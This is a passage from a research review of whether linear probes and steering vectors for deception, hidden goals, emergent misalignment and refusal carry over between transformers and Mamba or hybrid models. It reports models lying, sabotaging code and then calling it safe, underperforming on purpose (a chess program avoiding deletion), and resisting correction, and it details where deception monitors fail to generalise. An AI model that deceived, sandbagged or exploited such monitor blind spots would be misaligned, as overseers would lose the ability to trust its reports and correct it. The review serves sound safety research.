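Two models could have similar concepts and still encode them in ways that a linear probe cannot read. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect linear codes whatever the architecture. A language model turns a context x into a vector f(x) and has a vector g(y) for each possible next token y. It then computes

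p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens cancels the sum, which leaves

log [p(queen | x) / p(king | x)] = f(x)·[g(queen) − g(king)]

The difference between the two token vectors therefore determines the odds. Suppose "king" and "queen" differ only in gender, as do "man" and "woman", and the odds of the female word are the same for both pairs in contexts that leave gender open. Then g(queen) − g(king) and g(woman) − g(man) have the same product with f(x) for every such context x. The two differences are equal within the space that these f(x) span, so a single direction represents gender there.

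Equal odds are a strong assumption. They hold if concepts occur independently of one another, but concepts in real text often don't. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an argument about training. In some contexts, a word's probability should be almost zero, as with "king" when the ruler is a woman. To bring it there, the model has to keep increasing the relevant product. Under simplified conditions, gradient descent then turns each difference vector towards the direction that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. This direction is the same for every pair of words, so all the differences end up parallel. If the vectors also start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the context vectors turns the same way.

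In simulations with three to seven yes-or-no concepts, the average cosines between directions for the same concept were between 0.97 and 1.00. In a real model, LLaMA-2-7B, the cosines were much lower, but the difference between French and Spanish contexts still aligned more with the matching difference between tokens than with unrelated differences.

The derivation applies however the model computes f(x), whether with attention, a selective scan or both, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure is not specific to an architecture. This is a good argument for refit transfer but a weaker one for mapped transfer, because models with different geometries can make the same predictions. For any invertible matrix A, replacing f(x) with A f(x) and g(y) with (Aᵀ)⁻¹ g(y) leaves every probability unchanged but can alter the angles between concepts. Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient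 descent tends to make unrelated concepts nearly perpendicular, and they found this pattern in LLaMA-2. If both models in a mapped transfer had this pattern, a single rotation could align many of their concepts.

Two of the theory's assumptions matter more for hidden goals. First, the theory describes only the vector that the model multiplies with its output tokens, but researchers usually probe and steer at middle layers. The small recurrent networks that stored a sequence by magnitude are not counterexamples, because that code was in their memory rather than in that vector. Second, the theory assumes that the next token reveals the value of every concept, so it gives no reason to expect a direction for a goal before the model has an occasion to act on it.

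One reply is that the goal must eventually affect the output. For example, a model reporting on code it has sabotaged has to choose between "safe" and "unsafe", and the theory applies to that choice. But the theory predicts a direction for the word the model is about to write. An honest model that had missed the flaw would also be about to write "safe", so this direction might not distinguish a lie from a mistake.

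### Bad behaviour built from familiar characters

A representation of the speaker might explain why training a model on insecure code has broad effects when the code was unrequested but not when the user asked for it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, argues that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, because predicting text requires modelling what the people in it believe and want. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. On this account, a training example changes the model by providing evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so training on such examples makes the assistant more malicious elsewhere. If the user asks for insecure code, the same response shows only that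 the assistant follows instructions, and the broad effect disappears.

The account predicts that when an assistant deceives someone, the model represents this much as it represents deceptive people in its training text. Marks and colleagues cite several findings in its favour. Sparse autoencoders trained on a model before its assistant training usually still work afterwards, so that training appears to leave the model's concepts largely intact. In GPT-4o, one feature controlled how far harmful behaviour learned in fine-tuning spread to other topics. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the pre-training documents that activated this feature most were quotations from morally questionable characters.

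*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports much the same in four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning amplified features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and personas used to bypass safety training. Steering with single features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

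This would ease the shortage of labels for refitting, because investigators have plenty of stories about liars. They could run these stories through the suspected model, whatever its architecture, and train a probe on the activations, without a map from another model. The probe would only have to generalise from characters in the stories to the model's own assistant persona.

### Similar directions in different fine-tunes

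The most direct evidence that models reuse concepts for bad behaviour comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a model fine-tuned on different harmful data by computing a mean-difference direction for misalignment in each. According to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8, compared with nearly zero for random directions.

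Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether the similarity extends to the parts that produce the behaviour. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each model, they ranked 368 attention heads (the separate units within attention layers) by how much each head pushed the model towards that model's misalignment direction. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three models. Random rankings would produce about 0.001 such heads on average, although some layers are more likely than others to contain high-ranking heads.

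Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with that of the same heads in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. These figures come from only nine prompts, with sixteen answers to each. The finding about heads has no direct counterpart in a pure state-space model.

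*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. If general misbehavior is easier to learn, models trained on different harmful data sets should often learn it, which would plausibly explain such convergence.

Li and colleagues found that the similarity depends heavily on the training data. They computed misalignment directions for two transformers, using data sets that differed in format and subject. "As code" in the table means they rewrote the examples as programming tasks without changing the content.

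| Base model | Fine-tuning data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | bad medical advice; risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | risky financial advice; insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | bad medical advice; insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | bad medical advice; unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | bad medical advice; the same advice as code | 0.46 |
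| Qwen2.5-32B | bad medical advice; aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

Giving the same advice in a different format lowered the cosine to 0.46. In the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised them to 15.28%. A monitor built on one kind of misbehaviour could therefore fail badly on another, even when both models started from identical weights.

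A defender can reply that a mean-difference direction mixes the bad disposition with the format in which the model learned it, so low cosines do not prove that the disposition differs. The persona account also does not require a single direction, since a malicious character and a sarcastic one both give bad advice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found that fine-tuned models with similar overall rates of misalignment could have very different profiles across eight kinds of behaviour. That fits a range of bad characters better than one shared bad disposition, but it also means that a probe for one character may miss the others.

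Li and colleagues reject the persona account, in which fine-tuning switches a model to a general evil persona. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the harmful training data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the models gave worse answers to prompts closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and the severity of the answers across twelve combinations of model and data. In a separate comparison of four models, the average was −0.75 after fine-tuning but only −0.08 when the researchers instructed the original models to be evil. The correlation under the evil instruction varied widely between models, though. It was −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma.

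Their results also give some support to the optimistic view. If activations from before the fine-tuning predict where a model will misbehave after it, then fine-tuning builds on representations that already existed. Of the four models, Qwen3.5-27B, which is from a hybrid family, had the strongest correlation after fine-tuning on insecure code (−0.86), so this pattern at least does not depend on a pure transformer.

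Researchers still dispute whether the directions are stable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence of a consistent internal signature of emergent misalignment. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but this effect depended largely on differences in the length of the training responses.

### What a shared starting point can explain

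Fine-tunes of one model inherit the same weights, so each coordinate has roughly the same meaning in all of them, which makes high cosines between them less surprising. A raw cosine between Falcon-Mamba and Qwen would be meaningless because the two models assign their coordinates independently. The fine-tuning experiments therefore show that a model tends to reuse representations it already has, but they don't show whether a model of another architecture has corresponding ones. The evidence for that is the general similarity between language models.

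*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested whether misalignment directions transfer between base models from the Qwen, Llama, Ministral and Gemma families. Within a single model, steering with the misalignment direction changed the outcome on 21 to 51 of 115 test items in three of the four families, while random and perpendicular directions of the same size changed at most two. Directions from Gemma and Qwen also suppressed misalignment in other families. Llama responded to directions from other models, but its own direction worked poorly in them. If all four had converged on the same representation, transfer should have worked about equally well both ways. All four families are transformers, although the study describes them as architecturally distinct, so the results don't show transfer beyond transformers.

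Emergent misalignment also differs from a hidden goal because it is visible in the model's behavior. The models in these experiments give openly harmful answers, and researchers compute the direction by sorting the models' answers into good and bad. A model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave would give them no harmful answers to sort before then.

### From a character who lies to a model that lies

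A model can represent the concept of deception well without representing that it is deceiving someone now. An honest model that summarises a novel about a con man has to represent deception, so a probe trained on stories might flag the summary. The same probe might miss a model that reports a false test result in technical language unlike that of the stories. Similarly, the GPT-4o feature was active in chat data on prompts in which users tried to talk the model into a different character, so its activity alone does not show that the model has adopted one.

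Marks and colleagues would answer that the model uses the same representations for the assistant as for other characters, and that these representations cause its behaviour. Injecting a secrecy feature, which is active on text about people keeping secrets, makes the assistant secretive. This is good evidence that the model connects its general concept of secrecy to its own conduct. However, steering shows only that the feature is enough to produce secrecy, not that all of the model's secrecy depends on it. A stricter test would keep the subject of the text constant and vary only whether the model's own statement contradicts what it represents as true.

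Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. Concepts reused from pre-training may be easier to interpret than ones the model learns later, in which case researchers would mostly find reuse even if the model had also learned much else. They also describe a kind of goal that no persona holds. A model trained to keep users engaged, for example, might learn to switch to whichever persona holds a particular user's attention. Each persona could be sincere, while the pursuit of engagement lies in the mechanism that chooses between them. There is no reason to expect a probe trained on human liars to detect this, in a transformer or in any other architecture. Marks and colleagues expect that such goals would have more opportunity to form with much more post-training.

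## The case that the obstacle is the concept and not the architecture

A third position holds that if a deception probe failed on a Mamba model, it would usually be a mistake to blame the recurrent layers. Deception probes often fail within a single transformer when the kind of lie changes, so a failure on a new architecture may have nothing to do with the architecture.

A fair test therefore compares the new model with a transformer when both are tested on the same change in the kind of lie. Suppose a probe trained on one kind of lie in a transformer has an AUROC of 0.98 on that kind and 0.73 on other kinds. Researchers refit the probe on a hybrid model, and it scores 0.70 on the other kinds. That is 0.28 below the original 0.98, but 0.25 of the drop occurs without any change of architecture. If the refitted probe had scored only 0.70 on the kind of lie it was trained on, the architecture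 would be a much more likely cause.

### One model, several kinds of lie

Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test lie detectors on different kinds of lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open-weight models, in seven data sets. A statement counts as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie.

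Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four of these data sets using one transformer, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The training data included 1,000 examples from a separate collection of fabrications and honest answers. An ordinary linear probe read the model's response, while a follow-up probe read the last token after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and a prefilled "No". Moustafa and colleagues also trained follow-up probes on half of each benchmark data set and tested them on the other half. The table gives AUROCs at a layer one-fifth of the way through the model.

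| Kind of lie | Ordinary probe, other lies | Follow-up probe, other lies | Follow-up probe, same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous answer | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.94 |

The follow-up probes all read the same position in the same layer and differed only in the lies they were trained on. Each probe did well on lies of the kind it was trained on but was close to chance on other lies.

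The 0.14 is far below chance, so the ordinary probe usually ranked honest answers above lies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a fabrication and a false denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. But wording may explain much of the result. Al Zami and colleagues found that in the Llama-3.3-70B version of this data set, 125 of 139 lies deny knowing the answer, but only 135 of 2,000 honest responses do. Checking only whether a response denies knowledge, without using any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. A probe could score well on such data by detecting denials, or far below chance because denials happen to lower its output.

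To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared only responses that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest, so the response text alone could not distinguish them. Directions based on deceptive and honest role-play scored about 0.72, no better than the best random directions. A direction based on the difference between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer reached 0.793. The same approach worked clearly on Mistral, narrowly on Qwen2.5-72B and not on Gemma 3, where only 34 lies were available. The lies and honest responses still answered different questions, so some of the signal may come from the topics.

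For Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one data set averaged 0.983 on that set and 0.732 on the others. Six of the thirty pairings scored below chance. Al Zami and colleagues then tried to avoid the quirks of any one data set by using a mean-difference direction between deceptive and honest role-play. Across data sets, this direction beat the single-set probes by 0.09 to 0.18 on three transformers but fell 0.11 short on a fourth, Qwen2.5-72B.

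They suspected that Qwen had played the roles poorly. New prompts raised the share of its responses that were fully in role from 28% to 69%, but the direction still did worse than the probes, and the cause remains unknown. If Qwen2.5 had been the only hybrid among the four, this failure would have looked like an effect of architecture. Comparing one transformer with one hybrid is therefore not enough to attribute a failure to architecture, because transformers can differ this much among themselves.

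### Matching the probe to the deception

If deception takes several forms inside a model, a probe for the relevant form should do better than a general one. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B-IT. They gave the model factual statements with an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, and trained linear probes to tell which instruction it had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probes could not rely on whether the statement was true.

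Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and selections of tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. The layer's share was small partly because the Gemma probes used only layers 20, 25 and 31. In Al Zami and colleagues' tests of Llama, one type of instruction-based probe scored 0.109 on false denials of hazardous knowledge at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40.

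They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and forgery, and tested the resulting probes on ten data sets. A probe with generic instructions averaged 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, improved on that average by only 0.032. Choosing the best deception-specific probe for each data set improved on it by 0.108, to 0.797.

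The gain of 0.108 is an upper bound, because the researchers used the test labels to pick each best-scoring probe. Chance alone does not explain the gain, though, since a probe picked on half of a data set also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Matching probes to the kind of deception in advance worked less consistently. On artificial data sets for each kind, the matching probe was among the best three in 8 of 16 cases and beat the generic probe in 12.

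Even the ceiling is low compared with probes trained on the test data sets themselves, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Matching the kind of deception closed roughly a third of that gap. The rest may come from differences that the 16 categories miss, or from quirks of each data set that a probe can exploit. The categories also overlap inside the model. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated at 0.84 to 0.97, so these probes may be using much the same direction.

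Natarajan and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the probes detect an intent to deceive, but some of their examples suggest otherwise. The generic probe often flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about software faults in Boeing aircraft, which the model gave while playing a company spokesperson told to protect Boeing's reputation. The probe may therefore respond when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

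### More complex detectors have the same problem

These failures could come from the limits of linear probes. Moustafa and colleagues tried a probe that also used products of pairs of activations, but it did not consistently improve results. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned whole models to report their own lies. Such a detector can use any computation the model can learn.

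Hopkins and colleagues put open-weight models in 12 situations that encourage lying. In one, a model was prompted to act as a chess program whose operators would delete it if its rating rose too high, and it chose a poor move and defended it. Gemma 3 models were trained on transcripts from half the situations to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those kinds of lie, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the other half. Training on one kind of false claim of inability helped the models detect deliberately weak chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did.

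The lies were detectable. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, identified its own lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked, without fine-tuning. The Gemma detectors had apparently learned features of particular situations rather than a general way of recognising lies.

Adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not help the Gemma detectors, but the evidence is mixed. Linear probes that Al Zami and colleagues trained on all but one of their data sets averaged 0.850 on the one left out, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single set. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from a bigger and more varied training set, although its strongest probes are not linear.

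### A shared direction that one data set does not reveal

Poor transfer between two kinds of lie doesn't prove that the model represents them separately. Suppose every lie raises one activation by 1. Lies in role-play also raise a second activation by 2, perhaps because the scenes are dramatic, while lies in business reports lower it by 2. The mean-difference directions are then (1, 2) for role-play and (1, −2) for reports, with a cosine of −0.6. A lie in a report changes the role-play probe's score by 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, so the probe ranks lies in reports below honest statements. The direction (1, 0) still detects both kinds of lie, and averaging the two mean differences recovers it exactly.

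*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any of five types of truth, such as empirical, logical and fictional, worked well on the others. They almost entirely failed, with AUROCs of about 0.55, on lies that please the user and on a data set in which the prompt asks the model to be dishonest. In the second data set, a true statement counts as a lie because it defies the user's expectation, so a probe could detect truth correctly and still score badly. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every one.

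Their work also explains why the ordinary cosine is a poor guide. Two probe directions, w₁ and w₂, may differ mainly along dimensions in which the activations hardly vary, and these differences have almost no effect on the scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √[(w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂)]

This weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It describes well why a probe fails, but computing it requires a probe, and therefore labels, for both kinds of lie.

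In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for directions shared by different kinds of deception. They trained probes on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on other deception, including deliberate underperformance on evaluations. They split the role-play activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by the variance they explain, and searched for the ones that transferred best. With 14 components on average, the AUROC for underperformance rose from 0.606 to 0.832, close to the 0.869 of a probe trained on underperformance data. The same number of highest-variance components did much worse, so in this case the most prominent directions were not the ones that transferred best.

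The search used labels from the test data to choose components, so it shows that a transferable direction exists but not that anyone could have found it without those labels. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model choose components without test labels, by judging their descriptions. The components it chose closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the best selection for one insider-trading data set, but only 25% for underperformance. All of these results come from one model and one training set.

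Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found further evidence for a shared basis by ranking the attention heads that respond most to false statements and those that respond most to users' mistaken opinions. Across twelve transformers, a median of 67% of the top heads appeared in both rankings. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised the rate at which it agreed with users' errors from 28% to 81%, while its factual accuracy barely changed. But when a user's opinion had no right answer, many of the same heads wrote in an almost perpendicular direction, which suggests that two behaviours can share many attention heads and still need different linear probes.

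Training can also change the result when the architecture stays the same. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth and tested them on lies that please the user. The probes scored 0.74 in the original Llama-70B but 0.62 after chat training. As with Yap's risk-calibration probe, good detection did not guarantee control. Steering along directions for particular types of truth increased the model's confidence in correct answers, but steering along the general truth direction slightly reduced performance. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports differences between detecting deception and controlling it.

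### What counts as deception

A detector can also fail because the labels are wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

Some deception is closer to a reflex than a strategy. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it outside before. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may also have learned to respond to the name without aiming to mislead her. The same may be true of the Mamba model that Paulo and colleagues trained with a similar rule about "Bob", so their probes' success is weak evidence that they would detect strategic deception. To tell the two apart, researchers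 can change what the model believes about its listener and see whether its behaviour adapts.

Role-play makes labelling harder still. In one benchmark prompt, the model is a secret agent who must tell the president whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. The benchmark would label the reply dishonest, although inventing dialogue for a story is not deception. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written prompts like these, it often suggested AI safety researchers.

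A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini give up this identity. They argue that the prompt had changed its belief, in which case its claim to be Qwen was not a lie. By contrast, telling it to stop role-playing in scenarios like the secret agent's almost always worked. A label that assumes the model keeps the same belief in both contexts could therefore be right in one experiment and wrong in another.

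Hopkins and colleagues ran into these problems. They first labelled lies from signs such as a changed answer under pressure, then had GPT-5 review the candidates with full information about each case. The review changed about 25% of the labels overall, and 46% in cases where a model seemed to favour its own earlier output. GPT-5 was not fully reliable either. In samples of ten, it agreed with a human on every case of flattering the user but on only 60% of cases from games.

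A simple calculation shows how much such errors could matter. If a fraction ε of the labels in a balanced test set are wrong at random, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only

(1 − ε)² + ε(1 − ε) = 1 − ε

The first term covers pairs with two correct labels, which the detector ranks correctly. The second covers pairs with one wrong label, where both examples are actually of the same kind and the detector's ranking matches the labels half the time. With 25% of labels wrong, the maximum is 0.75, about what Hopkins and colleagues' detectors achieved on unfamiliar lies. But those detectors reached 0.95 on familiar lies, so if the labels are similarly accurate in both groups, at most about 5% of them can be randomly wrong.

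Systematic errors are a better explanation. If researchers count every changed answer as flattery, a detector can score well by learning to spot changed answers, which will not help it elsewhere. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. It could then give a false explanation without concealing anything, and training could not teach it to report the cause.

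Researchers could instead look for statements the model believes to be false, without asking whether it intends to deceive. This avoids some disputes about strategy but still requires knowing the model's beliefs, so some researchers now verify them before using a model organism as a test. Even perfect labels might not be enough. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program can often play a discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens a line for another, without having any component that represents the idea. If models deceive strategically in the same way, without a component that represents deception, no single direction will detect it in any architecture.

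### Refusal also has several directions

Refusal is a good test of whether having many directions is itself the obstacle. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed mean-difference directions for 11 sets of prompts. Some prompts asked for hateful or criminal content, while others were incomplete, asked for things the model could not do, or assumed that it had a body. In Gemma-2-9B, most cosines between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to zero. Each direction came from only 32 refused and 32 harmless prompts, so sampling error probably lowered the cosines, but related kinds of refusal had more similar directions.

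Despite these differences, steering along any of the directions made the model refuse. In Gemma, refusal rates rose to 92–100% for harmful prompts and 93–100% for harmless ones. Differences between directions are hard to detect when steering is strong enough to make the model refuse nearly every prompt, but Joad and colleagues report much the same pattern at lower strengths. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of refusal. For example, directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while safety directions produced warnings about harm or the law.

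In Gemma, removing the direction for any one category stopped at most 14% of refusals of harmful prompts, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81%. The corresponding figures were 39% and 70% for Llama 3, and 74% and 87% for Qwen. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus features specific to each kind.

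All three of these models are transformers, but Bosco and Srinivasan also steered refusal with a single direction in Falcon-Mamba-7B. Refit transfer is therefore possible for a concept with several directions, at least when they share a core. The Falcon-Mamba result does not show whether the more specialised directions also transfer.

Deception may have a similar structure, given the correlated probes in Gemma and the general truth direction in Llama. The practical difference is that researchers can label and average examples of every kind of refusal, but not of a form of deception they have never observed or cannot distinguish from role-play. Refitting a probe on a hybrid model doesn't solve this problem, and neither does mapping an existing probe across, because even a perfect map would carry over a direction that detects only the kind of lie in the probe's training data.

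## Which concepts have been tested on recurrent and hybrid models

Researchers who test linear methods on new architectures have mostly chosen easy concepts, as sceptics assume. Several studies have tried harder ones, with more mixed results than for refusal and harm.

### Seven behaviours in Mamba and RWKV

*Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025), the conference version of their 2024 work, covers the widest range of behaviours. It reports steering a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and a seven-billion-parameter RWKV model. It compares Mamba with the transformer BTLM-3B, which had the same pretraining text and chat fine-tuning data. It compares RWKV with Llama 2-7B-Chat, which differed in training as well as architecture, so only the Mamba comparison comes close to isolating the effect of architecture.

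The seven behaviours were coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. The test questions make these behaviours explicit, including several that safety researchers worry a model might hide. One corrigibility question proposes changing the model so that it uses more slang, then asks whether the model consents, with "yes" as option A and "no" as option B. A model hiding its resistance to correction could choose "yes". The steering vector is the mean-difference direction at the answer letter, so it captures the difference between giving a corrigible answer and giving an incorrigible one.

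The largest effects, 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, are best cases because Paulo and colleagues reported the layer with the largest effect at each steering strength. Steering changed many behaviours somewhat less in Mamba than in BTLM. It also had less effect in RWKV than in Llama 2, but the effect was more consistent. Stronger steering did not always produce more of the behaviour in Llama 2.

Paulo and colleagues also steered both models through their memory, by computing the mean difference in the recurrent state and adding it to the state. Steering the memory and the residual stream together usually had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of the two effects, perhaps because changing the residual stream already changes the memory. Changing RWKV's memory once, just before it began a story about dogs, made it write in French. Other vectors changed the tone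 or formality. All of these concepts are obvious in the text. Memory could matter more for latent properties, since a goal might be stored there without affecting the current token, but Paulo and colleagues left the search for hidden knowledge in the memory to future work.

The tuned lens also carried over, but it does not test for any particular concept. For each layer, it learns a linear map and an offset that turn the activations into a prediction of the next token. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, these predictions improved steadily with depth, which shows that the residual stream approaches the output gradually, in a form that a linear map can decode. The predictions would not reveal a goal that had no influence on the next token.

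The word "steering" can be misleading in the same way. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied selected activations by a constant and improved benchmark performance by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models. Their method does not involve a direction for any concept.

### Recovering an answer the model withholds

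The experiment with "Alice" and "Bob" comes closer to testing a latent property. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of Mamba and BTLM on each of eleven yes-or-no tasks, training them to answer correctly for Alice and to make a systematic error for Bob. For example, if the error in addition were adding one to the first digit of the sum, the model would accept 12 + 5 = 17 from Alice but 12 + 5 = 27 from Bob.

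Paulo and colleagues then trained probes on easy questions from Alice's prompts, using the correct answers as labels, and tested them, without retraining, on hard questions from Bob's prompts. They scored only questions where the correct answer differed from Bob's, so an AUROC of 1 means the probe's scores matched the correct answers, and 0 means they matched Bob's. The table gives the results for a mean-difference probe.

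| Task | Mamba | BTLM (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Science questions | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Hemisphere | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Multiplication | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Capitals | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Authors | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Addition | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Subtraction | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Squaring | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Modular addition | 0.49 | 0.55 |
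| Average | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Scores depended far more on the task than on the architecture. The two models' averages differ by 0.03, while Mamba's scores span 0.49 across tasks, and the two models' scores have a correlation of about 0.85. Probes failed on squaring and modular addition in both models. They probably failed on modular addition because the models did not know the answers, since Mamba's own answers to Alice's hard questions scored only 0.59. The failure on squaring is harder to explain, because Mamba's own answers scored 0.77 and BTLM's 0.76, yet no probing method exceeded 0.54 in either model.

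Most of the one large gap between the architectures in the study's summary table is probably a copying error. For logistic regression on pairs of contrasting answers, the table gives 0.76 for Mamba and 0.52 for BTLM. But BTLM's results for the individual tasks average 0.71, and 0.52 is its score on squaring alone.

Labels from trustworthy prompts were important. CCS, which learns without labels, averaged 0.71 in Mamba when Paulo and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easy prompts. When they trained it on a mixture of both names' prompts, it fell to 0.54, as it did in BTLM. An investigator who didn't know which prompts triggered the false answers would have to train on the mixture.

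The withheld answer is a fact about the world, whereas the latent property would be the model's separate rule for Bob. The prompt also shows when that rule applies, so a text search for "Bob" would find every affected question. A model that decided for itself when to mislead might provide no such cue.

To test for the change of rule more directly, Paulo and colleagues combined the probe outputs from all layers, fitted a normal distribution to the results for Alice's easy prompts, and measured how far other prompts fell from it. This anomaly detector needs no examples of misbehaviour. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 in Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 in BTLM, depending on the type of probe.

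Mamba thus did slightly better when the target was the correct answer and slightly worse when it was the change of rule. The gap was sometimes wide. On judging whether one sentence implied another, a detector based on logistic regression scored 0.60 in Mamba and 1.00 in BTLM. With mean-difference probes, the scores were 0.88 and 1.00. Mamba did better on squaring. These results are at most weak evidence that the less visible property transfers less well, because they come from one pair of models, the detector as a whole is not linear, and it may have responded only to the name.

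### Five traits in a Qwen3.5 hybrid

Yap tested broader dispositions in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a hybrid model, while it acted as an agent. Yap wrote pairs of prompts, one intended to bring out a trait and the other to suppress it. Yap then trained probes on sparse-autoencoder features and translated each probe's weights back into a direction in the residual stream. In each of 50 scenarios, the model could search the web, run code, read or write files, or ask the user for help.

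The table shows how far, in standard deviations, each of the five vectors moved the measures of its own trait and of autonomy at α = 2.

| Steering vector | Effect on its own measure | Effect on measured autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +0.94 | +0.94 |
| Eagerness to use tools | +0.62 | +0.68 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | +1.29 |
| Risk calibration | +0.40 | +1.29 |
| Deference | −0.52 | +0.52 |

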